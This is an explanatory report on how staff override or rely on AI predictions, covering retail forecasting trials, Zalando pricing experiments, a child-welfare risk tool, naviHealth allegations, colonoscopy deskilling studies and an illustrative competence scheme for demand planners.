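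Several companies have run trials that let staff override AI predictions. None compared trained staff with untrained staff, so the trials can't show whether training works. They do show which decisions staff tend to improve and which they tend to make worse, and an employer should know that before deciding what to teach.

### Two trials in spare-parts retailing

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at an American car parts retailer. A tool used local car registrations, the weather and each part's sales history to forecast demand for the part in each store, then flagged parts that the stores should stop stocking. The merchants, who choose what the stores sell, vetoed more than half of these removals, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*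 (2021).

For each part, the retailer randomly chose about 15% of the stores and removed the part from them regardless of the merchant's decision. In the other 85%, the merchant's decision stood. The trial ran for 12 months, and the main analysis covered 4,397 parts. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

The merchants' overrides raised profitability by more than 23% on growth-stage parts, which are fairly new to the market. But most of the parts were mature or declining, and overrides lost money on those. The gain on growth-stage parts is also more certain than the average loss, because it held up in all of the researchers' robustness checks, while the average loss was statistically significant only at the 10% level in several of them.

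Kesavan, Kushwaha and Dayton Steele later ran another trial, and *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports the results. Instead of vetoing decisions, the merchants could change the demand forecast for a part, which an inventory algorithm then used. The company assigned some parts to this arrangement and fully automated the others, using the model's own forecast. The trial covered 17,476 parts and 24 merchants. Letting the merchants change forecasts raised profitability by 4.92% on average.

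| | First trial (2020) | Second trial (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What merchants could change | Whether stores kept a part that the tool had flagged for removal | The forecast that went into the inventory algorithm |
| What the company randomised | Stores, separately for each part | Parts |
| Parts in the main analysis | 4,397 | 17,476 |
| Average effect of merchants' changes on profitability | −5.77% | +4.92% |
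| Effect on growth-stage parts | Gain of more than 23% | Gain, much larger than on established parts |

Both trials probably involved the same retailer, though neither study names it. In 2021 George Mason University reported that Kesavan and Kushwaha were working on further experiments with the retailer from the first trial, and the second trial also took place in automotive spare parts.

The average gain in the second trial depends heavily on a few parts and stores. When the researchers dropped the most extreme 2% of observations, the estimated effect shrank by more than four-fifths but remained statistically significant. Another retailer should therefore not count on gaining 5%.

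### Why the two results differ

In the first trial, merchants could override the tool only by vetoing its recommendations to remove stock, so a veto always meant predicting that the part would sell better than the tool forecast. Company records show that planners do worst when they raise forecasts, and a veto is much like raising one. In the second trial, merchants could also lower a forecast.

To use a veto, merchants also had to judge which stores would need a product, and they knew little about that. A merchant may hear that a new brake part is wearing out early but not know which stores will need replacements. The tool had local car registration data to help predict this. After the first trial, George Mason University suggested that merchants might choose the products and leave the algorithm to allocate them to stores. The second trial came close to this, because merchants supplied what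 they knew about demand and the algorithm made the remaining decisions.

However, the two trials also tested the merchants on different parts. The first covered only parts the tool had flagged as poor performers. In the second, the researchers ranked parts by gross margin (the previous year's unit sales times the profit per unit). The top fifth produced 97% of the net gain from the merchants' changes. In the third and fourth tenths from the bottom, the changes significantly reduced profit.

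Parts that a tool recommends removing probably sell slowly, so most of them would have ranked low on this measure. The merchants may therefore have been equally good in both trials, with the first mainly covering parts where their overrides do harm.

The share of new parts can't explain the difference. Only 521 parts in the second trial, or 3%, were in the growth stage. Merchants also raised profit on established parts with high margins.

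Both trials fit the idea that merchants help when they have private information. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore learns early which parts are in demand. Merchants talk to manufacturers regularly, but the algorithm has no access to these conversations. In the second trial, merchants' changes also raised profit more on parts from large suppliers.

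A sceptic could reply that the merchants knew nothing special and had merely noticed that the model's forecasts were always too low. Software could correct that without them. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele tested this by separating the merchants' effect on bias from their effect on random error. Let *e* be the model's error (the forecast minus actual demand) and *c* the merchant's change. The error after the change is *e* + *c*, and its variance is:

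> var(e + c) = var(e) + var(c) + 2 × cov(e, c)

Changes add their own variance, var(c), so they reduce the total only if they offset the model's errors strongly enough that cov(e, c) is below −½ × var(c). In the trial, var(c) was 2,361 and cov(e, c) was −2,065, so the merchants' changes added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770. Their average change was only 0.32, with a standard deviation of about 49, so they were not simply correcting forecasts that were always too low.

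The formula also shows how someone with real information can make forecasts worse. If the covariance had been −1,000, the merchants' changes would still have tended to be in the right direction, but they would have added 2,361 to the variance and removed only 2,000.

The two trials changed too many things at once to show which explanation matters most. To find out, a retailer would have to let merchants veto decisions on some parts and change forecasts on other, similar parts. Until then, it's too early to conclude that staff should always change a model's inputs and never its decisions, because the choice of parts may matter at least as much.

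On parts from large suppliers, the merchants' changes raised profit without making the forecasts significantly more accurate. An employer who judged the merchants by forecast value added would have missed this part of their contribution.

### Three levels of human input at a consumer-goods company

The merchants' success with new parts might suggest that people should take over whenever a model has little history to learn from. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, found almost the opposite. They studied a multinational maker of consumer goods that supplies one of China's largest online retailers. Its machine learning system forecast weekly demand in six steps, and the company randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for 50 weeks:

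- **Automation** (873 products): nobody changed anything.
- **Adjustable automation** (746 products): forecasters could step in at the two main steps. One estimated how the retailer's demand divided between regions, and the other set how much weight to give the company's own forecast and the retailer's.
- **Augmentation** (269 products): forecasters could step in at all six steps. The researchers limited the number of products because this was a lot of work for the 15 forecasters.

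All the forecasters had more than four years' experience and did not know about the experimental conditions. Products counted as new if they had been on sale for less than six months. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand. Revilla and colleagues measured error differently for the two time horizons, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| | Automation | Adjustable automation | Augmentation |
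|---|---|---|---|
| New products, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| New products, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| Established products, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| Established products, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |

For new products, letting forecasters step in everywhere more than doubled the error compared with automation. For established products, it halved the error in forecasts made 13 weeks ahead but made no significant difference to those made 2 weeks ahead, where limited intervention worked best.

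Revilla and colleagues argue that people see patterns that aren't there in short, noisy sales histories, but that over a longer period forecasters can use what they know about how such products usually sell. This seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why the spare-parts merchants did so well with new parts. The most likely explanation is that people can improve predictions for new products only when they have information the model lacks. The merchants could ask a manufacturer about early demand. The forecasters could ask colleagues about changes in marketing or production, but their model already had the scheduled promotions and the retailer's own demand signals.

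The results for new products are also less certain than the large differences suggest. If new products were spread evenly across the three arrangements, only about 70 received full human input. The analysis covers only the last of the 50 weeks, which fell in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Forecasters who relied on experience may have done unusually badly then.

### Blocking managers' discounts at Zalando

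Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, uses an algorithm to choose a discount of between 0% and 70% for each product in each country. Category managers, who each know one part of the fashion market well, can replace this with a bigger discount, but they have to set the same discount in every country, although demand may differ. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these overrides.

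Before the first experiment, the company used its own algorithm to predict each product's profit margin under the manager's price and under the algorithm's price. It ranked the overrides by the difference between the two predictions and included only the worse half in the experiment. Blocking those was less risky, because the managers' prices were unlikely to be better. The experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days.

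Blocking the discounts raised prices by roughly a third. Sales fell by 65% and revenue by 60%, but profit rose by 237%. Profit rose so much partly because the discounted products were earning very little. In one half of the group, they would have made a loss overall.

The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries for 13 days. In the treatment group, the company blocked every override, whatever its predicted quality. Across the whole range, this had no significant effect on revenue or profit, partly because managers had overridden only about 7% of the prices. Among the products with overrides, the results depended on the ranking:

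| Overrides that the company blocked | Change in revenue | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Worse half by predicted quality | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Better half by predicted quality | −51% | −32% |

The better half of the managers' discounts were therefore well worth having. A company that saw only the average for all the discounts would have missed this, and might have kept all of the overrides or banned them all.

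According to Huelden and colleagues, an algorithm can recognise a good override yet not choose that price itself because it must stay within safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. A manager can go beyond these limits. If the algorithm's prediction also favours the manager's price, the manager's judgement and the prediction are both reasons to think that going beyond the limits is safe.

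Zalando could use the ranking to block weak overrides automatically, but this might also block sensible ones, because the ranking reflects only the data the algorithm has. If a manager cuts the price of a coat because the style has just gone out of fashion, the algorithm may predict a poor margin and block the cut. It would be better to ask the manager for a reason when the algorithm predicts a poor margin, and to allow the override if the reason is good.

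Two weeks is also a short time in fashion retail. Products that didn't sell at the higher price may have needed bigger discounts at the end of the season. This matters most for the first experiment, where sales fell by almost two-thirds.

### Letting software correct the planner

In its experiments, Zalando either accepted or blocked an override. A company can also keep the planner's change but alter its size. Integrative judgment learning does this, using software that checks the planner's changes for bias and corrects the resulting forecast. It might, for example, halve a planner's increases but leave the decreases alone. The method is similar to the correction that Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues tested on the British manufacturers' forecasts.

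In *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen compared several ways of combining people and models in a laboratory experiment and a field study. Niels van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports that they found integrative judgment learning more accurate than letting planners make uncorrected changes, both in the laboratory and in most of the field comparisons.

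Brau and colleagues also proposed human-guided learning, in which the algorithm uses a person's judgment while training the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights on that judgment and on the model's predictions. Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting* describes the general approach as asking forecasters to share their information and then letting the algorithm take over. Human-guided learning performed about as well as integrative judgment learning, and better in some circumstances. It also beat four established methods, including a simple combination of the person's and the model's forecasts.

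Correcting a planner helps only if the planner's errors follow a pattern. Judging by the figures from the second spare-parts trial, a single correction for all merchants would have helped little there. The best one, multiplying every merchant's change by 2,065/2,361, or 0.87, would have reduced the variance by about 1,806 instead of 1,768, an improvement of only 2%. Separate corrections for increases and decreases, or for each merchant, might have done better.

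Software like this doesn't necessarily make planners better at their work. Van Hove, who works for a company that sells planning software, suggests recording the reason for each change and showing planners where their judgment tends to be biased. This would turn the changes into training material, but the proposal is untested.

### Which decisions staff should be able to change

The trials give employers a reason to let staff change the part of a decision they know something about. For example, a planner who hears that a customer has brought a promotion forward should be able to add it to the forecast. The ordering system can then work out how much stock each warehouse needs. The planner needs far more practice in finding out about promotions and estimating their effect than in setting order quantities.

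Experienced staff may not choose the right cases to override. In the second spare-parts trial, merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of established parts with high margins, where this raised profit, and for 79% of those with low margins, where it didn't. Based on the trial's figures, letting merchants change forecasts only for the top 30% of parts by margin would have gained about 7% more than letting them change any forecast.

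That estimate is probably optimistic, because it uses a cut-off the researchers could identify only after the trial. But even if the extra gain disappeared, the merchants would have had 70% fewer parts to review. A lighter workload may also improve the remaining decisions, since Zara's managers were more likely to depart from the system's prices when they had too many to check, according to IESE Business School. A rule based on last year's margin would need an exception for parts too new to have a margin for last year.

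Sales staff who negotiate prices seem to need similar limits. In a field experiment reported in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, giving staff a model's price raised profit on those quotes by up to 10%. The study also estimated the results of other arrangements, and the most profitable was to follow the model most of the time and the salesperson when the model lacked important information, as with uncommon products and unfamiliar clients.

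People who are given authority may not use it, or may not use it well. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that let local managers set prices. The managers didn't start doing so for two months, so a six-week trial would have shown no effect. When they did start, they tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

Managers also need protection from pressure by people who want a particular answer. In an observational study at a car-parts retailer, described in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, managers made worse stocking decisions when they gave in to independent store owners who wanted to hold less stock. A forecasting course wouldn't solve that problem, because the managers may have known the model was right.

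Overrides can also cause problems later. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) points out that when a manager changes a price, the sales data the algorithm learns from changes too. An employer should therefore record overrides in a form that the model's developers can use, even if each one looks harmless.

A company could use the same kind of experiment to test its training. It could pick half of its planners at random to take the course first, then ignore a random 15% of each group's overrides. If following the trained planners' overrides adds more profit than following the others', the course probably worked.

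## Cases and surveys from other workplaces

Even well-trained staff can miss a model's mistakes. They may lack the information that would reveal a mistake, work for a manager who punishes disagreement, or be out of practice at doing the task themselves. Experiments that last an afternoon rarely capture these problems. The evidence in this section comes from a child-welfare hotline, a company that manages nursing-home care, and four endoscopy clinics. Some of it is much stronger than the rest.

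### Wrong risk scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that gives most reports a score from 1 to 20. One model estimates the risk that a child will end up living outside the home, and another estimates the risk that someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that any child in the report receives from either model. If a child scores 18 or more on the first model, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker who wants to close it needs a supervisor's approval.

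The county later found that the tool had been miscalculating some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Most were identical or nearly so, but there were enough errors to study how workers responded.

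| Cases | Share that workers investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Cases shown a score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Other cases shown a score of 11 to 15 | about 30% |

Workers followed the mistaken "mandatory" labels more often than not, though less often than the correct ones. They did much better when a score was too low. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label about equally often whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. These decisions seem to have been good. In the 11 to 15 band, more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

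The workers had heard the call, and they could also open the county's records on the family, which contained the correct history even when the tool had read it as zero. A planner who can open the promotions calendar is in a similar position. Without the records, the workers would have had only the call to check the score against, and no course could have taught them which families' histories were missing.

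The 57% is an imprecise measure of over-reliance. De-Arteaga and colleagues count a label as mistaken if the tool would not have applied it when working properly, but a family just below the cut-off may still need a visit. Workers investigated about 45% of all cases anyway. The study also looked back at past decisions, so it can't separate the effect of the records from that of the workers' experience.

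These workers' experience may have mattered a lot, because they had learned to read the records before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

The workers also seem to have corrected individual cases without discovering the underlying fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs, but that they might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the records.

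### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

The hotline workers needed permission to close "mandatory" cases, yet they closed about a third of them. Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth Group, reportedly had much less freedom to disagree with a model.

naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly to older Americans. Its tool, nH Predict, estimates what care a patient will need and how long they will stay in a nursing home.

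Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, made the main allegations. They found that naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). The company's physicians deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed longer. Staff who didn't keep close to the predictions risked dismissal, according to STAT's summary of the series in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

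Ross and Herman also obtained records about a patient whose predicted stay was 16.6 days. The patient's insurer, another company, had hired naviHealth. A naviHealth medical director cited the prediction in asserting that the patient had recovered enough to lose coverage, and payment was denied two days later. The records show that the director used the prediction as an argument, but they don't show whether the director would have decided differently without it.

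UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. In Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, a spokesperson called it a guide to the help a patient may need and said that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company has roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. The memorandum says that they may approve coverage, but only a physician can deny it, after reviewing the individual patient. It also says that new physicians get eight to twelve weeks of training.

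Both accounts could be partly true. A coordinator may have the formal power to approve another week and still avoid using it because of a performance target. More training wouldn't help that coordinator, who may already know that the patient needs to stay.

A 1% target is also much harder for one employee to meet than for a whole company. Suppose the model predicts 17-day stays and is right on average, but patients' actual needs vary around that with a standard deviation of 5 days. Across 2,000 patients, the average stay would fall within 1% of the prediction about 87% of the time without anyone interfering. For a coordinator with 20 patients, the figure would be only about 12%. The coordinator could meet the target reliably only by changing when patients go home. STAT's summary describes an "overall" target but says that individual employees felt pressure to meet it, so it matters whether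 managers applied it to each employee.

Such a target would also make the model look better than it is. A planner can't make customers buy exactly 1,000 cases of iced tea, but a coordinator can influence when a patient leaves. If staff discharge patients on the predicted day, the predictions will look accurate even if many patients left too early.

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let two contract claims proceed. The plaintiffs' insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, and the plaintiffs argue that the company broke this promise by using nH Predict.

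In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). These records should help settle whether the reported targets existed and what happened to people who missed them. The judge left open whether the tool determined coverage. He or she also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That doesn't show that the tool caused the increase, because the insurer brought in the company and the tool together.

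The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The two sides have been arguing about whether UnitedHealth may add a new defence. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the defence concerns the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for their insurance, so it has little bearing on how staff used the tool.

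The 1% target is a well-reported allegation that no court has yet tested. Employers can still check their own bonus schemes and performance reviews for similar targets. The EU AI Act will require that people who oversee high-risk systems have authority, but granting it in a job description has little effect if their manager gives them a lower rating for using it.

### Polish endoscopists working without AI

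People who have both information and authority may still lose the skill to use them. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. Doctors are usually judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

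| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

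Other changes can confound a before-and-after comparison. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, says doctors might have found fewer adenomas just because they were tired or hurried. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

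The last row of the table gives the sceptics some support. Detection with AI was also lower than before AI was introduced, although this difference could be due to chance. Both rates would fall if the doctors were busier or the new patients had fewer adenomas. Loss of skill could also explain the pattern, but only if it was large enough to cancel out the help from the AI.

The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it appears. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

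### Later studies of lost skill

The closest attempt at a replication came from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

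| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the first and last phases.

For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a modest loss of skill is still possible. The less experienced doctors spent about two years in the study on average, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss.

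Pedersen and colleagues offer another way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Doctors may become less attentive while they expect regular help and recover once it is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to most employers, who will keep their AI systems and want staff to stay alert when those systems fail.

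A Japanese hospital kept its AI system, which it had installed in half of its endoscopy rooms. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. But a letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI. It suggests that AI may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. Since the study did not assign patients at random, the groups may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure. Still, an employer that checks only how many problems staff find could miss a decline in how many serious ones they find.

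The evidence that AI causes lasting loss of skill is therefore weak, and Budzyń and colleagues call their study "hypothesis-generating". There is even less evidence about people who learn a job with AI from the start. All the Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes an editorial warning that trainees could come to depend on AI, which would hide their weaknesses until someone takes it away.

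Some loss of skill may be acceptable. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and can spend the time on something else. Few planners, for example, need to calculate a seasonal average by hand. The loss becomes dangerous when people need the same skill to notice that the tool is wrong or to work without it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate checks of performance with and without it. These precautions are sensible, but none of these studies tested whether they work.

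### How common training and checking are

Researchers mostly rely on surveys to learn how many employees receive training or check an AI's output, since the cases don't show this. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including about 32,000 employees. Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne conducted it with the accounting firm KPMG in late 2024 and early 2025.

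Only 47% of the employees said they had received AI training. Among those who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Much of this use involved general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, so the figures are a poor guide to how planners treat a sales forecast.

The survey answers don't show that two-thirds of employees over-rely on AI. Someone who has relied on an unchecked output may do so every day or may have done it once. Doing so may also have been right, since checking every output of an accurate model can add more errors than it removes. The survey can't show whether the unchecked outputs were wrong.

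The figure for training is just as hard to interpret. An employee could answer yes after a 20-minute video or a 20-hour course, and the answer does not show what they learned. Even if trained employees reported checking more often, the training might not be the reason, because careful people may be more likely to sign up for a course.

People also can't report mistakes they never noticed, so the true share could be well above 56%. Under-reliance is even harder to report, because an employee who rejects a sound recommendation seldom finds out that it was sound.

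A survey of American endoscopists shows that people may notice little of a tool's effect on their own work. Calafiore reports that researchers compared 42 veterans' health facilities that received AI for colonoscopies with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell slightly at the others. Yet 40% of the surveyed doctors who had the AI perceived no effect on their detection rate, while 46% thought it had improved slightly and 2.4% markedly.

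Some of the 40% may have been right about themselves, since the improvement was an average. But it was too small for most people to notice. The doctors at these facilities each performed about 130 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so the average doctor found adenomas in five or six more patients than before. They also could not tell which of those adenomas they would have missed without the AI.

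Companies may also overstate their good practice, because people are inclined to say yes when asked whether they do something that sounds responsible. The companies in Fildes and Goodwin's survey probably did this when they said they recorded the reasons for forecast changes.

An employer can get better answers by asking staff about specific recent work. It is easy to say yes to "Do you check the forecasts?", but "Which forecasts did you change last Monday, and what did you look at first?" is harder to answer for someone who didn't check them. The employer can then compare the answers with its software's records. These might show that a planner who reported checking every forecast approved 2,000 of them in 40 minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds each.

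## A competence scheme for a demand-planning team

A fictional retailer is preparing for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. It has 12 demand planners, a planning manager, four buyers and a model owner, who looks after the forecasting model and its data. Every Monday the model forecasts the coming week's sales for each of 6,000 products, with an 80% range.

The scheme below is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Some parts are based on experiments or company records, but others, such as the pass mark, are judgements that another employer could reasonably make differently.

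### Step 1: Map who sees, changes and acts on the forecast

The planning manager picks 20 recent orders and traces each one back to the model's forecast, asking everyone who handled it what they saw and what they changed. Working from an organisation chart would be quicker but would miss people who change figures informally.

In three of the 20 orders, a planner had raised the forecast for a promotion, and a buyer who had heard about the same promotion then raised the order too. Buyers could see the final forecast but not the reason for the change. The retailer decides that only planners will allow for expected sales. Buyers will change an order only because of supply problems, such as a late lorry, and will tell the planner if they hear about a promotion. The manager also finds that an agency worker changes forecasts every August without any training.

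Some changes to a forecast don't affect the order. Suppose iced tea comes on pallets of 240 cases, the warehouse holds 300 cases and the retailer wants a buffer of 100. A forecast of 1,000 cases then calls for 800 more, which means ordering four pallets. If a planner raises the forecast to 1,050, the order is still four pallets. In one extreme case, reported in *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran retail data through a simulated planning system and found that an added control changed only 15 of 681 plans. The retailer therefore has its software show planners whether a change would alter the order before they spend time justifying it.

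### Step 2: Set the competence for each role

The manager writes requirements that somebody could fail. The choice of exercises is a judgement.

| Role | Competence needed | How the person shows it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, including agency staff | Tells sound forecasts from faulty ones and estimates the effect of information the model lacks | Test on 40 past cases | First and final answers, both reliance scores, model version |
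| Planning manager | Tells a good reason for an override from a poor one, and skill from luck | Reviews 20 past overrides and a report on two planners' results | Marked exercise |
| Buyer | Turns a forecast and its range into an order, using the costs of shortage and surplus | Works out orders for ten products | Marked worksheet |
| Model owner | Knows which data the model receives and where it does badly, and can trace a fault | Finds the cause of three past faults | Fault reports and a dated list of weak spots |

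### Step 3: Decide what to teach

The course takes two half-days, and planners spend most of that time working on cases.

| Planners practise | Basis |
|---|---|
| Reading ranges and checking them against past sales | Judgement: the arithmetic is sound, but no trial described earlier tested this lesson |
| Estimating only the effect of what the model doesn't know | Evidence: experiments in which this reduced forecast errors |
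| Recognising this model's weak spots | Evidence, but mixed: people predicted a model's failures better overall and worse in some subjects |
| Finding faulty forecasts among sound ones that look odd | Evidence that meeting failures reduces over-reliance; adding odd but sound forecasts is a judgement |
| Leaving random movements in sales alone | Judgement, based on company records of needless changes |

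To find the model's weak spots, the model owner sorts last year's forecasts by circumstance and looks for groups with many errors. At this retailer, the model does badly when somebody enters a promotion after Friday noon, when a product has recently sold out, and when a product is less than eight weeks old. Planners get a one-page list of these weak spots, along with examples that look similar but are not weak spots, such as a promotion entered on time.

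Planners state private information by answering four questions: what they know, whether the model already has it, how much difference it made last time, and how likely it is. For example, a planner learns that a rival shop will probably close for a refit. The model has no data on this, the last refit added 90 cases, and the planner thinks this one is 70% likely to go ahead. The planner therefore adds 63 cases, which is 70% of 90.

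The course spends little time on written explanations of individual predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Step 4: Test planners on 40 past cases

The model owner takes 40 cases from the retailer's records and disguises the product names. In 14 cases, the forecast was badly wrong for a reason the planner can find in the case file, such as a missing promotion. The other 26 forecasts were sound, though 10 look odd.

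The faults need a visible cause because nobody can recognise random errors, as Schemmer and colleagues point out. The files must also contain only what people knew at the time of the forecast. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn against replaying old forecasts with the final promotions calendar, which would show planners promotions that nobody had entered by then.

Faulty forecasts are much more common in the test than at work, because otherwise each planner would see too few of them to be scored on. Schemmer and colleagues did the same in their 16-case test, where half of the advice was wrong although their model was right 86% of the time. A planner's score therefore shows whether they can tell good forecasts from bad ones, but not how many faults they would catch in an ordinary week.

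For each case, the planner writes down an estimate, sees the model's forecast and then gives a final figure. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts advice as good if following it would have improved the person's answer. Here, the forecast is good advice if it was closer to actual sales than the planner's first estimate. The planner has followed the model if their final figure is closer to the forecast than to their first estimate. The manager sets aside cases where the forecast and the first estimate were within 5% of each other.

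Two planners, Ruth and Owen, each disagree with the model in 30 cases. The pass mark of 0.70 on each measure is a judgement.

| | Ruth | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the model when its figure was better | 16 of 18 | 10 of 18 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | **0.89 (pass)** | **0.56 (fail)** |
| Kept their own figure when it was better | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| **Relative self-reliance** | **0.42 (fail)** | **0.92 (pass)** |
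| Chose the better figure overall | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

If a test gave only an overall mark, Ruth and Owen would appear equally good, although they need different training. Ruth gives up her own sound estimates, so she should practise checking the case file for what the model has missed. Owen rejects sound forecasts from the model and should practise on ones that look odd but proved accurate.

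*To Rely or Not to Rely?* also combines the two kinds of reliance in a ratio, dividing how often someone follows good advice by how often they follow bad advice. Ruth would score 1.5 and Owen 6.7, so Owen would look far better even though both chose the better figure 21 times. The retailer therefore keeps the two scores separate.

Twelve cases give only a rough measure of self-reliance. A planner needs 9 out of 12 to pass. Someone who keeps their own better estimate 80% of the time in the long run would still fail about one time in five, and someone who does so only half the time would pass about one time in 14. A planner who narrowly fails therefore takes a second set of cases before anyone draws a conclusion.

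Neither measure covers mistakes that the planner and the model share, though Raees and Papangelis note that an older scoring method counts these as over-reliance. The retailer includes four products whose sales records don't show that they were out of stock, which could mislead both the planner and the model. It reports separately how many of these the planner catches.

### Step 5: Keep a log of overrides

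The software locks the model's forecast and stores the planner's figure beside it. A typical entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 1,000 cases |
| Planner's forecast | 1,300 cases |
| Size and direction | 300 cases up (30%) |
| Reason | Promotion missing from the model's data |
| Evidence | Customer's email; the last promotion added 310 cases |
| Planner and time | Owen, Monday 10:40 |
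| Actual sales, added later | 1,250 cases |

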